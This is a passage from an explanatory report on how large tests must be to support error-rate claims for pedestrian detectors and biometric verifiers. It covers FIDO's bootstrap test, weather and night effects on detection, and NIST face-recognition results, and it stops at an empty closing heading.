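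Filming longer sequences barely helps. Doubling each sequence to 600 frames raises the effective sample size by less than one trial, while filming 100 more sequences doubles it. Small correlations also matter when the groups are large. With a correlation of 0.01, the 30,000 frames have an effective sample size of about 7,500.

A tester can't estimate r from a test with no errors, because there is no clustering to measure. One workaround is to raise the threshold until the detector starts to miss people, measure how those misses cluster, and assume that the rarer misses at the normal threshold cluster in much the same way. That assumption may be wrong, since the rarest misses could have different causes.

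Repeated attempts are still worth collecting when they take little extra effort. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take the same effort, one with 240 volunteers making one attempt each and one with 200 volunteers making six each. Given the design effect, the 1,200 attempts yield a more precise estimate than the 240 unless the correlation exceeds 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman advise recruiting as many people as is practical, then collecting enough attempts from each to satisfy the rule of 3 or the rule of 30, on different days if possible.

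### FIDO's 245 people

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, certifies fingerprint and face verifiers. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) includes an unusually full public calculation of test size. The strictest laboratory test for false accepts has a limit of 1 in 10,000 and requires at least 245 subjects.

Each subject enrols and then verifies several times. The laboratory stores the results and later compares each person's verification samples with everyone else's record. The 245 people form 245 × 244 / 2, or 29,890, pairs. If no pair matches falsely, the rule of 3 gives a bound of 3/29,890, almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The FIDO Alliance requires only 80 percent confidence, which lowers the bound to about 0.0054 percent. At that confidence, 180 subjects would be enough for a test with no false matches, but the alliance still requires 245.

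If there are false accepts, the laboratory uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new crews from the existing one to estimate how much the result would vary with a different crew. The procedure comes from the ISO/IEC standard on biometric testing, and Mansfield and Wayman describe the same steps.

1. Draw 245 subjects at random from the 245, putting each one back after the draw, so that some subjects appear twice or more and others not at all.
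2. For each subject drawn, draw 244 of the other people's records in the same way.
3. For each subject drawn, draw from that person's own verification transactions in the same way.
4. Compute the false accept rate for the resulting set of comparisons.

The laboratory does this at least 1,000 times and finds the rate that 80 percent of the results fall below. If that rate is under 1 in 10,000, the system passes.

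To find out how many errors this allows, the FIDO Alliance simulated a test with five transactions per person. Each of the 245 people was compared five times with each of the other 244 people's records, for a total of 298,900 comparisons. A system exactly at the limit would average 30 false accepts. In the simulation, the 80 percent bound reached the limit at 23 errors, a measured rate of about 1 in 13,000. At 95 percent confidence, the system could have made only 17 errors. The alliance has since raised the requirement to ten transactions per person, which doubles the comparisons without adding people.

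These comparisons are far from independent, since each person appears in thousands of them. Strict independence would require each person to appear in only one pair. The 245 people make 122 such pairs, and the rule of 3 then gives a bound of 3/122, or about 2.5 percent, which is about 245 times the limit. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 with strictly independent pairs would take about 60,000 people. For fingerprints, the alliance lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects, provided there are at least 123 people. With only 123 people, there are 61 independent pairs and the bound is nearly 5 percent.

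Mansfield and Wayman nevertheless recommend using every cross-comparison. The full set is unbiased and, despite the dependence between comparisons, gives a smaller uncertainty than comparing only a random subset of pairs. Discarding 29,768 of the 29,890 pairs would allow a simple formula but lose information. The true uncertainty lies between the two bounds, at a point that depends on how the errors cluster.

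### What clustered errors would change

The simulation distributed its false accepts at random over the 298,900 comparisons. If real false accepts are concentrated among a few people, the 23 allowed errors can be consistent with a much wider range of true error rates.

Suppose all 23 errors come from one "wolf", a subject whose samples match 23 other people's records. In about 26 percent of the bootstrap's redrawn crews, this person appears at least twice and brings about twice as many errors. The 80 percent bound excludes only the worst 20 percent of redrawn crews, so it rises to roughly 1 in 7,000 and the system fails. This is the right result, because 23 errors from one person are weaker evidence than 23 from different people.

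The 23 errors could all come from one "lamb", a subject whose record falsely matches 23 different strangers. The procedure redraws subjects as users, but it draws a new set of records for each user, so it never repeats or drops the lamb's record for the whole crew at once. It would therefore treat the errors as if they were spread across many records, and the system would pass, even though another crew of 245 might contain two lambs.

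Fogliato and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in two bootstraps often used for face recognition, both of which resample people in only one of their two roles in a comparison. By their formulas, when the test crew is large, the simpler bootstrap captures only about a quarter of the variance that comes from people appearing in many comparisons. They also simulated test sets of 50 people with five images each and checked how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true false accept rate. Intervals from both bootstraps contained it less than 95 percent of the time, as did intervals from the formula that treats all comparisons as independent. The formula's intervals became less reliable as the test grew, because they shrank faster than the real uncertainty did.

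They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for error rates that works well near zero, with an effective sample size estimated from the data but never set below half the number of people. For FIDO's crew of 245, that minimum is 122, the number of strictly independent pairs. When there are no errors to estimate from, their method uses the minimum, so an error-free test of 245 people cannot support a claimed error rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

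That is very cautious, but an invented example shows why some caution is reasonable. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a record that accepts 10 percent of strangers, and nobody else's record accepts any. The overall false accept rate is then exactly 1 in 10,000. A crew of 245 has a 78 percent chance of including no such person and so producing a clean test, with no false accepts. Under the rule of 3, that chance should be about 5 percent. If two people in 1,000 have such records, the false accept rate is twice the limit, but the chance of a clean test is still 61 percent. Bootstrapping can't correct for this, because it resamples only people who were in the crew. False matches in real systems are probably less concentrated than this, but a clean test can't show how much less.

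The calculation may change because the standard it is based on is under revision. A draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), was open for comment until 15 September 2026.

### One test for each condition

Testing a claim about an average takes far fewer trials than testing the same claim for every condition. Supporting a claim that a detector misses at most one person in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. If the claim has to hold separately in daylight, dusk and darkness, in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, at three distances, and with the person in full view or partly hidden, there are 72 combinations, and testing them all takes 215,640 encounters without a miss. Spreading the original 2,995 over the 72 combinations leaves about 42 in each, enough to show only that the miss rate in any one combination is at most about 7 percent.

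An accurate average can also mislead. A detector that misses 5 percent of people in one of the 72 combinations, and nobody in the others, has an average miss rate of 0.07 percent if the combinations are equally common. The detector meets the claim, but its miss rate in that one combination is 50 times the claimed rate.

Testers can reduce the number of encounters needed by varying one factor at a time. The example has 12 levels in total across light, weather, distance and visibility, so this would take about 36,000 encounters. This approach only works if a detector that works in darkness and in fog also works on a foggy night. Alternatively, the maker can claim a higher miss rate for the hard conditions. Supporting a claim of 1 miss in 100 in fog takes only 299 encounters without a miss, but that rate may be too high for pedestrian safety.

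Splitting the crew weakens a test of false matches even more, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. Each third of a 245-person crew has about 82 people but only about 3,300 pairs, a ninth of the total. The rule of 3 then bounds the false accept rate within a group at about 0.09 percent, nine times FIDO's limit, even if every pair were independent. The FIDO Alliance's optional comparison by age, gender and skin tone covers only false rejects. Because a group may have as few as 50 people, FIDO set a slightly looser limit for groups, so that an ordinary one would rarely fail by chance.

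The alliance's main test varies lighting, pose or finger moisture somewhat across each person's transactions and pools the results. If a product switches to a different configuration at night, such as an infrared camera, the laboratory has to test each configuration. A maker that lists very diverse environments may also need repeated tests or a larger test crew. But the laboratory doesn't have to test environments that only make the system reject more honest users, so a certificate may be little evidence of how often a phone falsely rejects people in bright sun.

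### Many tests and one pass

Even a good detector will almost certainly fail somewhere if it is tested in enough conditions. A detector whose miss rate is a tenth of the limit in each of 20 conditions has a 74 percent chance of no misses in any one condition, but only about 1 chance in 400 of no misses in all 20. The tester will be tempted to repeat the failed test, but keeping only the better result also gives a detector that deserved to fail an extra chance to pass.

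Testing many versions of a product raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a maker has 20 versions, all with a true error rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing a 95 percent test, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If the test requires only 80 percent confidence, five such versions give a 67 percent chance. The certificate for the version that passes looks the same as one for a maker that submitted a single version once. A maker can also test 20 conditions and then limit the stated operating domain to the ones the detector passed.

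A tester who knows how many attempts there were can easily correct for them. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5 percent over 20 tests, the tester can allow each test a 0.25 percent chance. The natural logarithm of 0.0025 is about −6, so the rule of 3 becomes a rule of 6 and each test needs twice as many trials. Finding out the number of attempts is harder, because makers have little reason to report the versions that failed in private.

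### When more trials stop helping

These calculations account for chance and assume that the trials come from the conditions the system will meet in use. If they don't, adding more trials won't fix the test. Mansfield and Wayman warn that larger tests bring diminishing returns, because beyond some size the choice of volunteers and environment causes more error than the limited number of trials.

More trials make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct the bias in a test whose conditions differ from those in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of people by day and 1 percent at night. If 30 percent of its encounters in use are at night, its true miss rate is 0.37 percent. If only 10 percent of the test trials are at night, because night filming is expensive, the measured rate will tend towards 0.19 percent. The standard error falls to the size of this bias, 0.18 percentage points,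 at only about 600 independent trials. At 60,000 trials, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.23 percent, far below the true rate.

The FIDO Alliance excludes anyone under 18 from its test crew and advises against including identical twins, so extra comparisons within such a crew don't show how well a system works on a child's or a twin's phone. It also lets a laboratory collect all the samples in one visit. Mansfield and Wayman report that systems generally perform far better shortly after enrolment than weeks or months later, as people's appearance and habits change. They suggest waiting two or three weeks before testing fingerprints and one or two months before testing faces. A laboratory that tests everyone on the day they enrol will therefore tend to underestimate the false reject rate, however many transactions it records.

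To look for such bias, they suggest comparing the error rate of any under-represented group with the overall rate, and repeating part of the trial under different conditions. In the day-and-night example, a tester who has already run 600 trials would learn more from 200 extra encounters after dark than from 20,000 more in the original mix.

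## How do darkness, weather, distance and occlusion affect person detectors?

Testers who want to run 200 extra encounters in darkness or fog can create or find those conditions in three ways. The cheapest is to degrade clear images with software. They can also collect images of real nights and storms, but then they can't control the rest of the scene. Or they can make rain, fog or darkness on a test site and point real sensors at a dummy through it. The choice matters because the methods can give different results. Object detectors rarely fail in software-made darkness, yet in one set of night tests two of the three cars hit a dummy on more than 80 percent of runs.

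### What the sensor loses

A person looks smaller in the image the farther away they are. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 52-degree field of view, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 167 pixels high at 20 metres and 42 pixels high at 80. A car is about as tall but three or four times as wide, so it covers several times as many pixels at the same distance. Detectors therefore usually detect cars from much farther away than people.

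Fog removes contrast, and it removes more with every metre. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 percent of its original value. At distance d in fog with visibility V, the share of contrast that remains is

0.05^(d/V)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a pedestrian keeps 55 percent of their contrast at 20 metres, 30 percent at 40 metres and 9 percent at 80 metres. A distant pedestrian is therefore small and faint, and a detector that can handle either problem alone may fail when they occur together.

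In the dark, a camera collects less light, so random noise makes up more of each pixel's value. Raindrops scatter light and stick to the lens, and wet roads add reflections. If a parked car hides everything below someone's shoulders, the detector has to recognise the person from their head and shoulders.

### Degrading clear images with software

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established the usual method for testing image classifiers under degraded conditions in 2019. They applied effects such as noise, blur and snow to a standard test set at fixed levels of severity and measured how much accuracy fell. Michaelis and colleagues extended the method to object detectors the same year. Every detector is tested on the same degraded images, and the labels stay correct because nobody in the scene has moved. The method's weaknesses are that the effects are artificial and that the usual set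 includes snow, frost and fog but not rain or darkness.

In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues applied 14 of these corruptions to thermal images from a surveillance dataset in which every labelled object is a pedestrian. Their detector had been trained on ordinary photographs and then on thermal images. Its average precision was 93.7 percent on clean images and averaged 56.4 percent across the corruptions at the highest severity. It scored 88.9 percent under heavy image compression, 50.9 in fog, 13.5 in snow and zero when the software cut the contrast. The thermal training had raised its score on clean images from 71.2 percent to 93.7, but lowered its score at the reduced contrast from 47.5 percent to zero.

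Tests at fixed severity levels show how a detector performs at each level but not where it starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu search for that point in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). They record what a detector finds in a clear image, then add an effect in steps of 2.5 percent until the detector's output changes. They call the severity at that step the first failure coefficient. They average it over 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from a general collection. The table shows some of the averages, where 100 percent means the output did not change even at the strongest effect.

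| Simulated condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Darkness | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| All seven conditions tested | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest treating the average fog level at which a detector first fails as an operating limit, so that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70 percent fog. But its first failures had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points around that average, so if they were roughly normally distributed, it failed on about one image in six before the fog reached 52 percent. A safe limit would have to be near the bottom of that distribution, and 100 images are too few to locate it. The 70 percent figure also doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres,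 so a car could not detect when it had reached the limit.

The severity scale is also uneven. In simulated snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step and then rose again as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the software that draws the snow, because all the detectors reacted at the same time. The test is limited as a measure of pedestrian safety because it follows only the object that the detector recognises best in each image. A detector can therefore pass if it still finds a car but misses the person beside it.

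### Collecting images of real weather

*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,010 real traffic images from public archives and dashcams, covering rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, flooding, tornadoes and wildfires. Annotators marked 42,924 objects in six classes, including people. The researchers trained a version of the detector YOLOv11 on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. It found about 62 percent of the labelled objects in rain, 32 percent in snow, 22 percent in fog and 15 percent in wildfire smoke. Larger and newer detectors did not do consistently better on the whole collection.

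These figures pool all six classes, so they don't measure how often the detector missed people. Cars make up 85 percent of the labelled objects in snow but 48 percent in wildfire scenes, where 37 percent are people. Part of the gap between the snow and wildfire results may therefore come from the objects in the images. The dataset's proportions imply that the fog images contain about 250 people, about 50 of them in the test portion. Even if each person were an independent trial, a miss rate measured on 50 people would be uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way.

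Labelling also hides some missed detections. Chen and colleagues told annotators to mark only objects they could identify confidently and to leave out heavily obscured silhouettes. This keeps bad labels out, but a pedestrian whom neither the annotator nor the detector can make out does not count as a miss. Thicker fog leaves more pedestrians uncounted, so the measured miss rate is too low in the worst conditions. A car with radar might still have detected these people.

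The same images are relevant to whether a vehicle can tell that it has left its operating domain. Chen and colleagues asked four general-purpose AI models to name the weather in 700 of the images, 100 for each condition. The best model got 76 percent right and the worst 72 percent. The test had no clear-weather images, so it measures how well the models distinguish kinds of bad weather but not how often they would give false alarms in clear weather.

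A dataset can partly solve the problem of mismatched scenes by including photographs of the same places in good weather. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, ACDC, that does this for 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow. However, its labels divide each image into regions, so testers cannot use it directly to count missed people.

### Small, hidden and unlit pedestrians

The Eurocity Persons Dataset labels only people, and its final standings give separate results for day and night and for easy and hard cases. The table compares log-average miss rates for the leading detector, SPNet, and for a standard Faster R-CNN that the dataset's team submitted in 2019.

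| Subset | SPNet, day | SPNet, night | Faster R-CNN, day | Faster R-CNN, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 4.2% | 6.6% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| Small | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.6% | 35.9% |
| Occluded | 21.6% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 70.1% |

At night, Faster R-CNN's miss rate on the reasonable subset doubled, while SPNet's rose by only 2.4 points. City streets are usually lit, so these figures may not apply to unlit country roads. Occlusion raised SPNet's miss rate far more than darkness did. By day, its miss rate on partly hidden people was five times its rate on the reasonable subset, compared with slightly under four times for Faster R-CNN. So better detectors had reduced misses of people in plain view by a larger proportion than misses of hidden people. SPNet's entry dates from March 2020, and no later entry beat it on occluded people before the benchmark closed. The closest, from October 2022,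 had a daytime miss rate of 23.0 percent.

The gap in detection performance between fully visible and partly hidden pedestrians matters more than the averages suggest, because people who step out from behind parked cars are partly hidden when the car has the least time to brake.

### Making rain and fog on a test site

On a test site, researchers can change the weather and keep everything else the same. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a test road in Virginia where towers spray artificial rain. A car with cameras, radar and lidar drove past a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy, and the researchers labelled 1,231 of its camera images, taken at distances from 4 to 250 metres. They ran detectors trained on general photographs, without adapting them to the road.

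Their measure is the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. The researchers score each image by multiplying the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one, then estimate how the average and spread of this score change with distance. From this they find the largest distance at which the score has, say, at least a 50 percent chance of exceeding 0.5. They repeat this for many pairs of cut-offs and average the resulting distances, in metres.

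The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives the results for the car and the pedestrian separately. Averaged over the five object detectors tested, they are:

| Condition | Car | Pedestrian dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80 m | 22 m |
| Rainy day | 61 m | 19 m |
| Rainy night | 23 m | 12 m |
| Rainy night with street lights | 29 m | 7 m |

Even on a clear day, the detectors reliably detected the pedestrian at only about a quarter of the distance at which they reliably detected the car. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 15 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming firm braking and a half-second delay, and more on a wet road. The average detection distance on a rainy night is shorter than this stopping distance. A braking system could act sooner than these averages imply, because they include very strict cut-offs, but the margin is small.

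Street lights unexpectedly lengthened the average distance for the car but shortened it for the pedestrian with all five detectors, possibly because a person in headlights stands out against a dark background and street lamps light the background too. The result could also be chance, since each condition has only 230 to 352 images of one dummy, taken in sequence, which amount to far fewer independent trials. The study included no clear nights, so it can't show whether darkness does more harm in rain than in dry weather.

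The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry. Pilot tests found that the poncho made the dummy easier to see, so the researchers kept it on in dry conditions too. This makes the comparison between conditions fair, but pedestrians without ponchos may be harder to detect than any of the figures suggest.

Fog is harder to keep constant than rain. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with fog until visibility was about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while it cleared to 100 metres. Layers of fog drifted as they met the cold floor and walls, so the researchers recommend averaging over at least 30 seconds of images. They placed a pedestrian dummy at set distances of up to 50 metres and repeated the test in five strengths of rain. Without rain, the detector YOLO11 detected the dummy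 at 50 metres with a confidence of 0.72. In the heaviest rain, 100 millimetres an hour, it missed the dummy at 40 metres, while another detector, DETR, detected it with a confidence of 0.87.

Fadl and colleagues report confidence scores rather than miss rates, and scores from different detectors are not directly comparable. DETR may simply give higher scores. A fair comparison would first set both detectors to the same false alarm rate.

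Artificial rain may also differ from its nominal intensity. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements at an outdoor rain field in Germany, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At a French facility, a setting of 175 produced about 139. A lidar should lose returns as rain gets heavier, but in an indoor experiment they describe, one recovered some returns at the top setting. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Xia and colleagues also measured rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven at a single setting, so a sensor's result can depend on its line of sight through the spray.

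The main paper on the Virginia tests gives the rain rate as 64 millimetres an hour, but its supplement gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40. Anyone trying to repeat the test elsewhere would not know which rate to use.

### Testing sensors and whole cars at night

Production cars have sensors and software that benchmark detectors lack, so they need their own tests. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars sold in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its 2026 tests, meaning variations such as darkness, clutter or a slightly different path. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026) fitted a production camera and a long-range radar to a car and used robots to drive it towards a target. They counted how often each sensor detected the target and compared its position readings with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres.

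Darkness affected the camera far more than any other layer, lowering its detection rate and distorting its estimates of distance and speed. Changing the approach angle also worsened the camera's performance at long range. The radar hardly changed, because it emits its own radio waves and needs no light. Perez and colleagues conclude that makers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the braking software, without buying better sensors.

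That conclusion may not hold for pedestrians, since all the targets were cars, which reflect radar much more strongly than people do. The study also left out rain, fog and dirt, because Euro NCAP accepts data from public roads for those. The researchers didn't vary the target's appearance because makers train sensors on real people and cars, and the sensors might not recognise an altered dummy.

Clothing can make a large difference. In tests reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, in four outfits and three levels of street lighting. Two of the cars had serious trouble. The table shows how much speed they lost on average before reaching the dummy, with headlights on low beam. Lux measures the light falling on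 the crossing, and the US government recommends 20 lux.

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, no street light | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, no street light | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
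| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern like the one on road workers' clothes that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Overall, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda in 88 percent. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit it in only one run, when the dummy wore strips in 10 lux of light, and even then the car slowed by 82 percent. So available technology could handle the task. IIHS does not know why the other two cars failed or how many other models would.

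The Honda had earned the grade "advanced" in IIHS's regular night test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, but that grade did not predict its results with other clothing. More light did not always help, since the Honda did worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10.

Newer cars appear to avoid pedestrians better at night. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, reports that the cars tested avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60 percent of night runs, up from none in similar tests in 2019. Carrier Management (2025) reports that 95 percent of daytime collisions were avoided. High-visibility clothing did not reduce avoidance by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

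Crash records show a similar pattern to the track tests. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but made almost no difference on dark roads. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) cites this finding as background to the clothing tests.

### When a second sensor helps

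A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a visible-light camera and a thermal camera each miss 10 percent of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, the pair misses only 1 percent. If both sensors miss the same 10 percent because of fog, the pair still misses 10 percent. Braking only when both sensors agree reduces false alarms, but if the misses are independent, the pair then misses 19 percent.

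Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, measured the benefit for pedestrians alone. They collected 8,281 sets of three aligned images, from an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal one. Near-infrared cameras, common in night surveillance, record reflected light just beyond what people can see, while thermal cameras record body heat. The researchers trained one detector to accept any combination of the three. Its average precision was:

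| Sensors | Match at 50% overlap | Match at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Near-infrared | 72.6% | 20.2% |
| Thermal | 92.8% | 52.2% |
| Ordinary and near-infrared | 91.6% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary and thermal | 96.1% | 66.3% |
| All three | 97.1% | 67.8% |

The two weakest sensors together nearly matched the thermal camera, which suggests that they often missed different people. Adding near-infrared to a pair that already included thermal gained only about one point. The results don't separate day from night, so they don't show how much each sensor contributed in either. Because every image contains at least one pedestrian, they also don't show how often a combination would raise a false alarm on an empty street.

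Adding sensors can also make detection worse. Bie and colleagues extended five existing fusion methods to take all three inputs, and two of them scored below the thermal camera alone: ProbEn reached 86.3 percent and INSANet only 50.4. The researchers attribute INSANet's result to its fixed weights, which don't reduce a sensor's influence when its image is poor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the methods were designed for two sensors. But a car faces the same difficulty when glare or dirt spoils one of its cameras, and its software has to work out which input to rely on.

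Heavy winter coats hold in body heat, so people's upper bodies look fainter in thermal images, as Bie and colleagues note. Medeiros and colleagues tested detectors on real thermal images after training them only on daytime ones. Faster R-CNN's average precision, pooled over people and five other classes, was 93.0 percent in fog but 47.8 at night and 28.0 in rain. Thermal cameras need no light, so the night result was probably poor because roads, cars and buildings give off different amounts of heat after dark, which changes how they look.

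Sensor fusion cannot detect a person who is hidden from every sensor. Cameras, thermal cameras and lidars on the same car have nearly the same viewpoint, so a parked van can hide a child from all of them. Spacing the sensors farther apart helps a little. Even when the system detects a person, the car may not act on the detection, as the Tempe crash showed.

### How well does simulated degradation predict the real thing?

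Most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it is discouraging. Simulated darkness hardly affected the detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested, and they concluded that these detectors could work effectively at night. Faster R-CNN did not fail until the images were 98.8 percent dark on average. But on the Eurocity leaderboard, a detector of the same type missed twice as many people in real night images as in daytime ones, and the production camera in the Euro NCAP study also did much worse in the dark. A darkened daytime image keeps much of the detail that daylight provided, which a camera at night doesn't capture. Real night images also contain headlights and glare, which the software did not simulate.

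Results for simulated and real fog also differ. In Pettersen and Zhu's simulations, all four detectors tolerated fog better than rain. In Chen and colleagues' real images, the share of objects a detector found in fog was only about a third of the share it found in rain. The comparison is rough because the simulated and real fog may not be equally thick. But a filter that adds haze without accounting for each object's distance can't reproduce the loss of contrast with distance that makes real fog dangerous.

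For thermal cameras, by contrast, simulated fog seems to overstate the loss in detection. It cut a pedestrian detector's score from 93.7 to 50.9 percent, while a detector of the same type scored 93.0 percent in real fog on a different set of images. Thermal radiation often passes through light fog better than visible light does, so an effect designed to make photographs look foggy can degrade thermal images too much.

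The most direct evidence concerns whether simulation can identify the better of two detectors. Medeiros and colleagues found a simple way to make thermal detectors more robust: averaging a detector's weights from before and after thermal training. The table compares this averaged detector with the ordinary thermally trained one. The simulated column uses pedestrian images at the highest severity, and the real column averages results from rain, night, fog and indoor scenes.

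| Detector | Gain under simulated corruption | Gain in real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +18.7 points | +0.1 |
| FCOS | +15.3 points | −1.6 |
| RetinaNet | +12.6 points | −1.1 |

The averaged versions' large gains in simulated conditions almost disappeared in real conditions, where two of the three detectors got slightly worse. A fourth detector, YOLOv8, gained 4 points in real conditions on the same measure. The researchers describe the real-world improvement as consistent, and the averaged versions score higher on a stricter measure that also rewards precise boxes. The real images also include cars and other objects, so the change of task may explain some of the difference. Still, an engineer who chose an averaged version for its simulated scores would have gotten a much smaller improvement than expected.

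Simulation is still a cheap way to find weaknesses. The detector that scored zero at low contrast had a real flaw, and its makers would want to know about it before paying for tests in a fog hall. Simulation is much less reliable for estimating a miss rate or deciding in what weather a car may drive.

A matched test would show how far to trust a given filter. Testers would photograph a dummy from the same spot in clear air and in measured fog, apply the filter to the clear image, and check whether the detector misses the dummy in the same cases in the filtered and real fog images. The images that Fadl and colleagues published would allow a small version of this test, because their dummy stood at the same marked distances in dry air, rain and fog.

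## How do poor images and covered faces affect biometric recognition?

A car's person detector has to work with whatever its camera records, but the operator of a border gate can ask a traveller to step closer, take off a hat and try again. The operator also chooses the camera, the lighting and where people stand. Face recognition works best where staff control all of this, and its error rates rise as they have less control.

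At a fixed threshold, one poor picture mainly adds false non-matches, so most of the harm falls on honest users. Blur, shadow or a turned head lowers the similarity score between two pictures of the same person, but blurring one of two strangers' pictures rarely makes them look alike.

### Error rates by kind of picture

NIST runs the same software on several collections of pictures and reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) at a fixed false match rate (FMR). The table gives the lowest FNMR any developer achieved in NIST's updates of October and November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. Applicants pose for visa photos, cameras in the immigration lane take border photos on arrival, and self-service machines take kiosk photos, often of people who aren't facing the camera.

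| Pictures compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 0.28% |
| Kiosk photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 3.72% |

In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the best false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of genuine matches wrongly rejected, was 0.06 percent when both images were visa photos. The best rate was 0.14 percent when comparing border photos with visa photos, and 3.72 percent when comparing kiosk photos with border photos.

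The software rejects slightly more genuine pairs with mugshots than with visa and border photos, even though mugshots are posed and NIST allows ten times as many false matches for them. Police probably took the photos in some pairs years apart, and when Grother and colleagues inspected failed pairs, they found that some mugshots carried the wrong name.

A buyer gains much more from a better camera than from switching among the leading vendors. On kiosk pictures, the nine leading developers all had error rates between 3.72 and 4.19 percent. Old software is a bigger risk. NIST slides from 2025 compare algorithms by the date NIST received them. At a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate fell from 28 percent for the oldest to under 0.2 percent for the newest.

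These figures all assume a threshold set for the images being tested, so an airport that adds kiosks but keeps its old threshold may get a different false match rate as well as more misses.

The pattern is similar when software searches a gallery. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* gives the August 2026 results of one developer's algorithm and of the version NIST tested a year earlier. According to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026), NIST normally reports the miss rate at three false positives per thousand searches. The visa and border result uses that setting, and the others presumably do too.

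| Gallery and search picture | Miss rate, 2025 version | Miss rate, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Visa photos, border photo | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| Mugshots, webcam photo | 0.82% | 0.55% |
| Border photos, border photo | 2.42% | 1.21% |
| Visa photos, kiosk photo | 5.16% | 4.74% |
| Mugshots, profile photo | not given | 7.50% |

In one year, the developer halved its misses on border photos but cut those on kiosk photos by only 8 percent. Progress on kiosk photos has been larger over a longer period. In 2021, Grother and colleagues found that miss rates on these photos, which were not originally meant for face recognition, were often above 20 percent even with the more accurate algorithms. The software performed poorly when faces were cut off at the edge of the picture or heads were tilted far down, as they might be when someone reads a screen.

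The algorithm's 7.50 percent for profile photos ranked only twenty-sixth, but being able to match a side view to a frontal one is fairly new. Grother and colleagues called it a long-sought milestone and said a few algorithms could do it about as accurately as the best software of 2010 matched frontal photos.

### Why the best algorithms still fail

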